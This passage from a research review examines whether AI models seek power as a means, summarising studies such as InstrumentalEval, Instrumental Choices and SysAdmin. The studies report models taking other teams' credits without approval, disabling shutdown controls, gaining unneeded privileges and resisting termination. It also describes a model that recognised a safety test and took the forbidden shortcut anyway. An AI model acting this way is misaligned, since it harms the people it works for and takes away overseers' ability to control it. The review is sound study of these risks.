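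What a model is rewarded for in training also matters. The 2025 benchmark InstrumentalEval contains 76 written tasks that assign the model goals such as running a climate conference or widening access to education. In one task, the model reports daily to a boss who may replace it if its project looks likely to fail. The project has fallen behind because a team member is ill. A second model judges whether the answer shows behaviour such as deception, avoiding shutdown or making copies of itself.

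*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on these tasks. The versions were saved during the model's training. The rate was 25% after the model learned from example answers and 38% after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Developers then rewarded it for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The rate rose to 46% early in this stage and fell to 12% by the end. For a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% at the first of these stages to 22% at the last.

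We would not expect this fall if better reasoning alone made models more inclined to seek power. One explanation is that solving an equation gives a model no reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. But the numbers are rough, since two judges agreed on only 69% of the answers on average and on 55% at the peak.

### Changing how useful the means is

If a model reasons about means, it should take a shortcut more often when the shortcut is more useful. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this with seven office tasks on a simulated computer. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of money. The model can reduce the service's costs and ask for a larger budget, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to disable a shutdown control or use an account with more computing power.

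Ten models did each task three times in each of eight versions, which makes 1,680 runs. A program checked what the models had done on the computer, so the count did not depend on how they explained themselves. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. These are the rates for six of the versions:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
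| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The two versions that permit the shortcut come closest to the test we want. They differ only in how useful the shortcut is, and the rate fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. A fixed preference for taking other teams' credits would not produce that difference. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, and it lowers *q*, the chance of success without the shortcut. In most runs where a model took the shortcut, it had tried the official route first.

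Raising the stakes made no difference, although a larger *v* should make an agent try harder. This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because the shortcut could hardly improve the models' chances. They completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, and if *p* − *q* is close to zero, (*p* − *q*) × *v* stays small even when *v* is large. A better test would raise the stakes while the official route is blocked.

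The models also differed greatly. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route in the cloud task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves establish convergence across final goals. All seven tasks were assigned to the models, and a model may have only one goal throughout, to finish whatever it is given. Training that rewarded finished tasks could also have taught it to try another method when the first one fails, without reasoning about what resources are good for.

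### Threatening the model with termination

In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models worked as administrators of a simulated Linux computer and completed 2,800 tasks. In half of the tasks, the researchers warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. They looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as gaining unnecessary privileges or setting up permanent access.

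A judging model flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. After correcting for the judging model's errors, the researchers estimated rates from 0% to 5.6% for the different models. The warning alone did not raise the rate, which was 1% with it and 2% without it. To check that the method could detect power-seeking, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and continue when told to stop, and the judging model flagged all 40 of those runs.

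Even the 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably overstates its ambition, because the model sometimes started the next job on its list before anyone had assigned it, apparently by mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat as an employee afraid of dismissal might. When its pass rate was 69%, it went back to fix earlier failures and said openly that it was trying to get above 70%.

Both experiments mainly count actions that break a rule or exceed the task, whereas much of the evidence about people concerns lawful means, such as working longer hours. A low rate therefore doesn't show that resources are of little use to models. Office workers also sometimes use another team's budget when the proper form gets no result, but nobody gave people these tasks, so we can't say whether 5% is high or low compared with people.

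### What models say they value

When Schwartz and Bardi surveyed people in 63 nations, power came last among ten types of value. Models seem to give similar answers. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such research, reports that models' answers tend to oppose power and achievement.

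Models could have learned this ranking from people's writing, or training could have taught them to sound modest. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that training towards preferred behaviour makes models express more similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models clustered tightly, and most were further from the closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. A hundred models with similar data and training may therefore have a very small effective sample size.

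The answers are also weak evidence about behaviour. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 versions of various models a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, and asked them to rate responses to everyday and AI-related dilemmas, choose between responses, and write their own. Power came last in both the choices and the written answers. But among the 14 versions that could be compared, a model's questionnaire profile had almost no correlation with the values in its written answers (0.04). The order of the options also affected the choices of all 18 versions with enough data to check.

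People, like AI models, don't always act on the values they state. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave people and models the same values questionnaire and a set of choices, and found only a modest match between stated values and choices in both groups. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between models' stated values and actions persisted across 4,941 scenarios, even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

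Models also cannot stand in for people in such surveys. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models answering as people over 80 overstated how much that group values tradition by roughly a factor of three.

### Prompts and recognizable tests

Short additions to a prompt can greatly change the results. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short passages to the InstrumentalEval tasks. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act and keep control of the resources it needed, and the other forbade deception and resisting shutdown. One version of the Qwen3 model showed instrumentally convergent behaviour in 82% of its answers with the first passage and 3% with the second. Because both figures depend on the added passage, neither is the model's "real" rate. Telling a model to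 preserve its ability to act is close to ordering it to seek power, so the 82% is better evidence that the model follows instructions than that it seeks power on its own.

Models may also behave differently if they realize they are in a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they could count only cases where the model wrote it down. In ten of those 11 runs, the model did not take the shortcut. In the other, a Gemini model suspected a safety test and took the shortcut anyway. Since models rarely took the shortcut overall, 11 runs are too few to show whether recognizing a test changes what they do.

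*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory.

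### One experiment for people and models

The most useful next study would give people and models the same tasks while varying the goal, the price of a means to that goal, and the odds that the means would help. Participants could each run a small online project. Some would raise money for a clinic, and others would finish a translation or protect a garden's birds. All could buy more control over a shared budget, and the researchers would find the highest price each would pay.

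Let *G* be what the extra control is worth as a means. If success is worth 100 points and the control raises its chance from 40% to 70%, then *G* is 30. We can describe the highest price a participant will pay as

*W* = *a* + *b* × *G*.

Someone who wants control only as a means pays up to 30 points when *G* is 30 and nothing when control is useless, so *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Someone with a fixed taste for control pays the same whether or not it helps, so *b* = 0. A participant who pays 5 points for useless control and 35 when *G* is 30 has both motives, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. Convergence predicts that *b* will be clearly above zero for all the goals, not just for raising money. Participants who dislike risk would not follow the line exactly, so the researchers would have to measure attitudes to risk separately.

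The design would need a few additions:

- **Own and assigned goals.** A model with an assigned goal is more like an employee than like someone with a lifelong project. People should therefore do some tasks for an employer and others for a cause they have chosen.
- **Surplus.** *Human Values Matter* (2026) separates power-seeking from self-preservation by asking whether an agent gathers more than it needs for short-term survival. The same rule would separate a participant who is keeping a project alive from one who is building up a reserve.
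- **Better odds than people ever get.** An agent that holds back when it would probably fail might not do so when success is nearly certain. A simulation can safely offer near-certain control over everyone's budget.
- **Different training text.** Models like the four that Tice and colleagues trained could take part. If stories about AI changed *a* but not *b*, imitation would explain the taste for control but not the response to its usefulness.
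- **Awareness of the test.** Researchers could tell half of the people and half of the models that they were in an experiment, and compare them with the rest.

Running each model a thousand times would measure its *a* and *b* precisely, but each model would still count as only one case. The study would need models from different developers, with different data and training, including some trained on as little human writing about ambition as possible. If those models, whatever their goals, paid for control only when it helped achieve them, the result would be hard to explain by evolved drives or by imitation of ambitious people.
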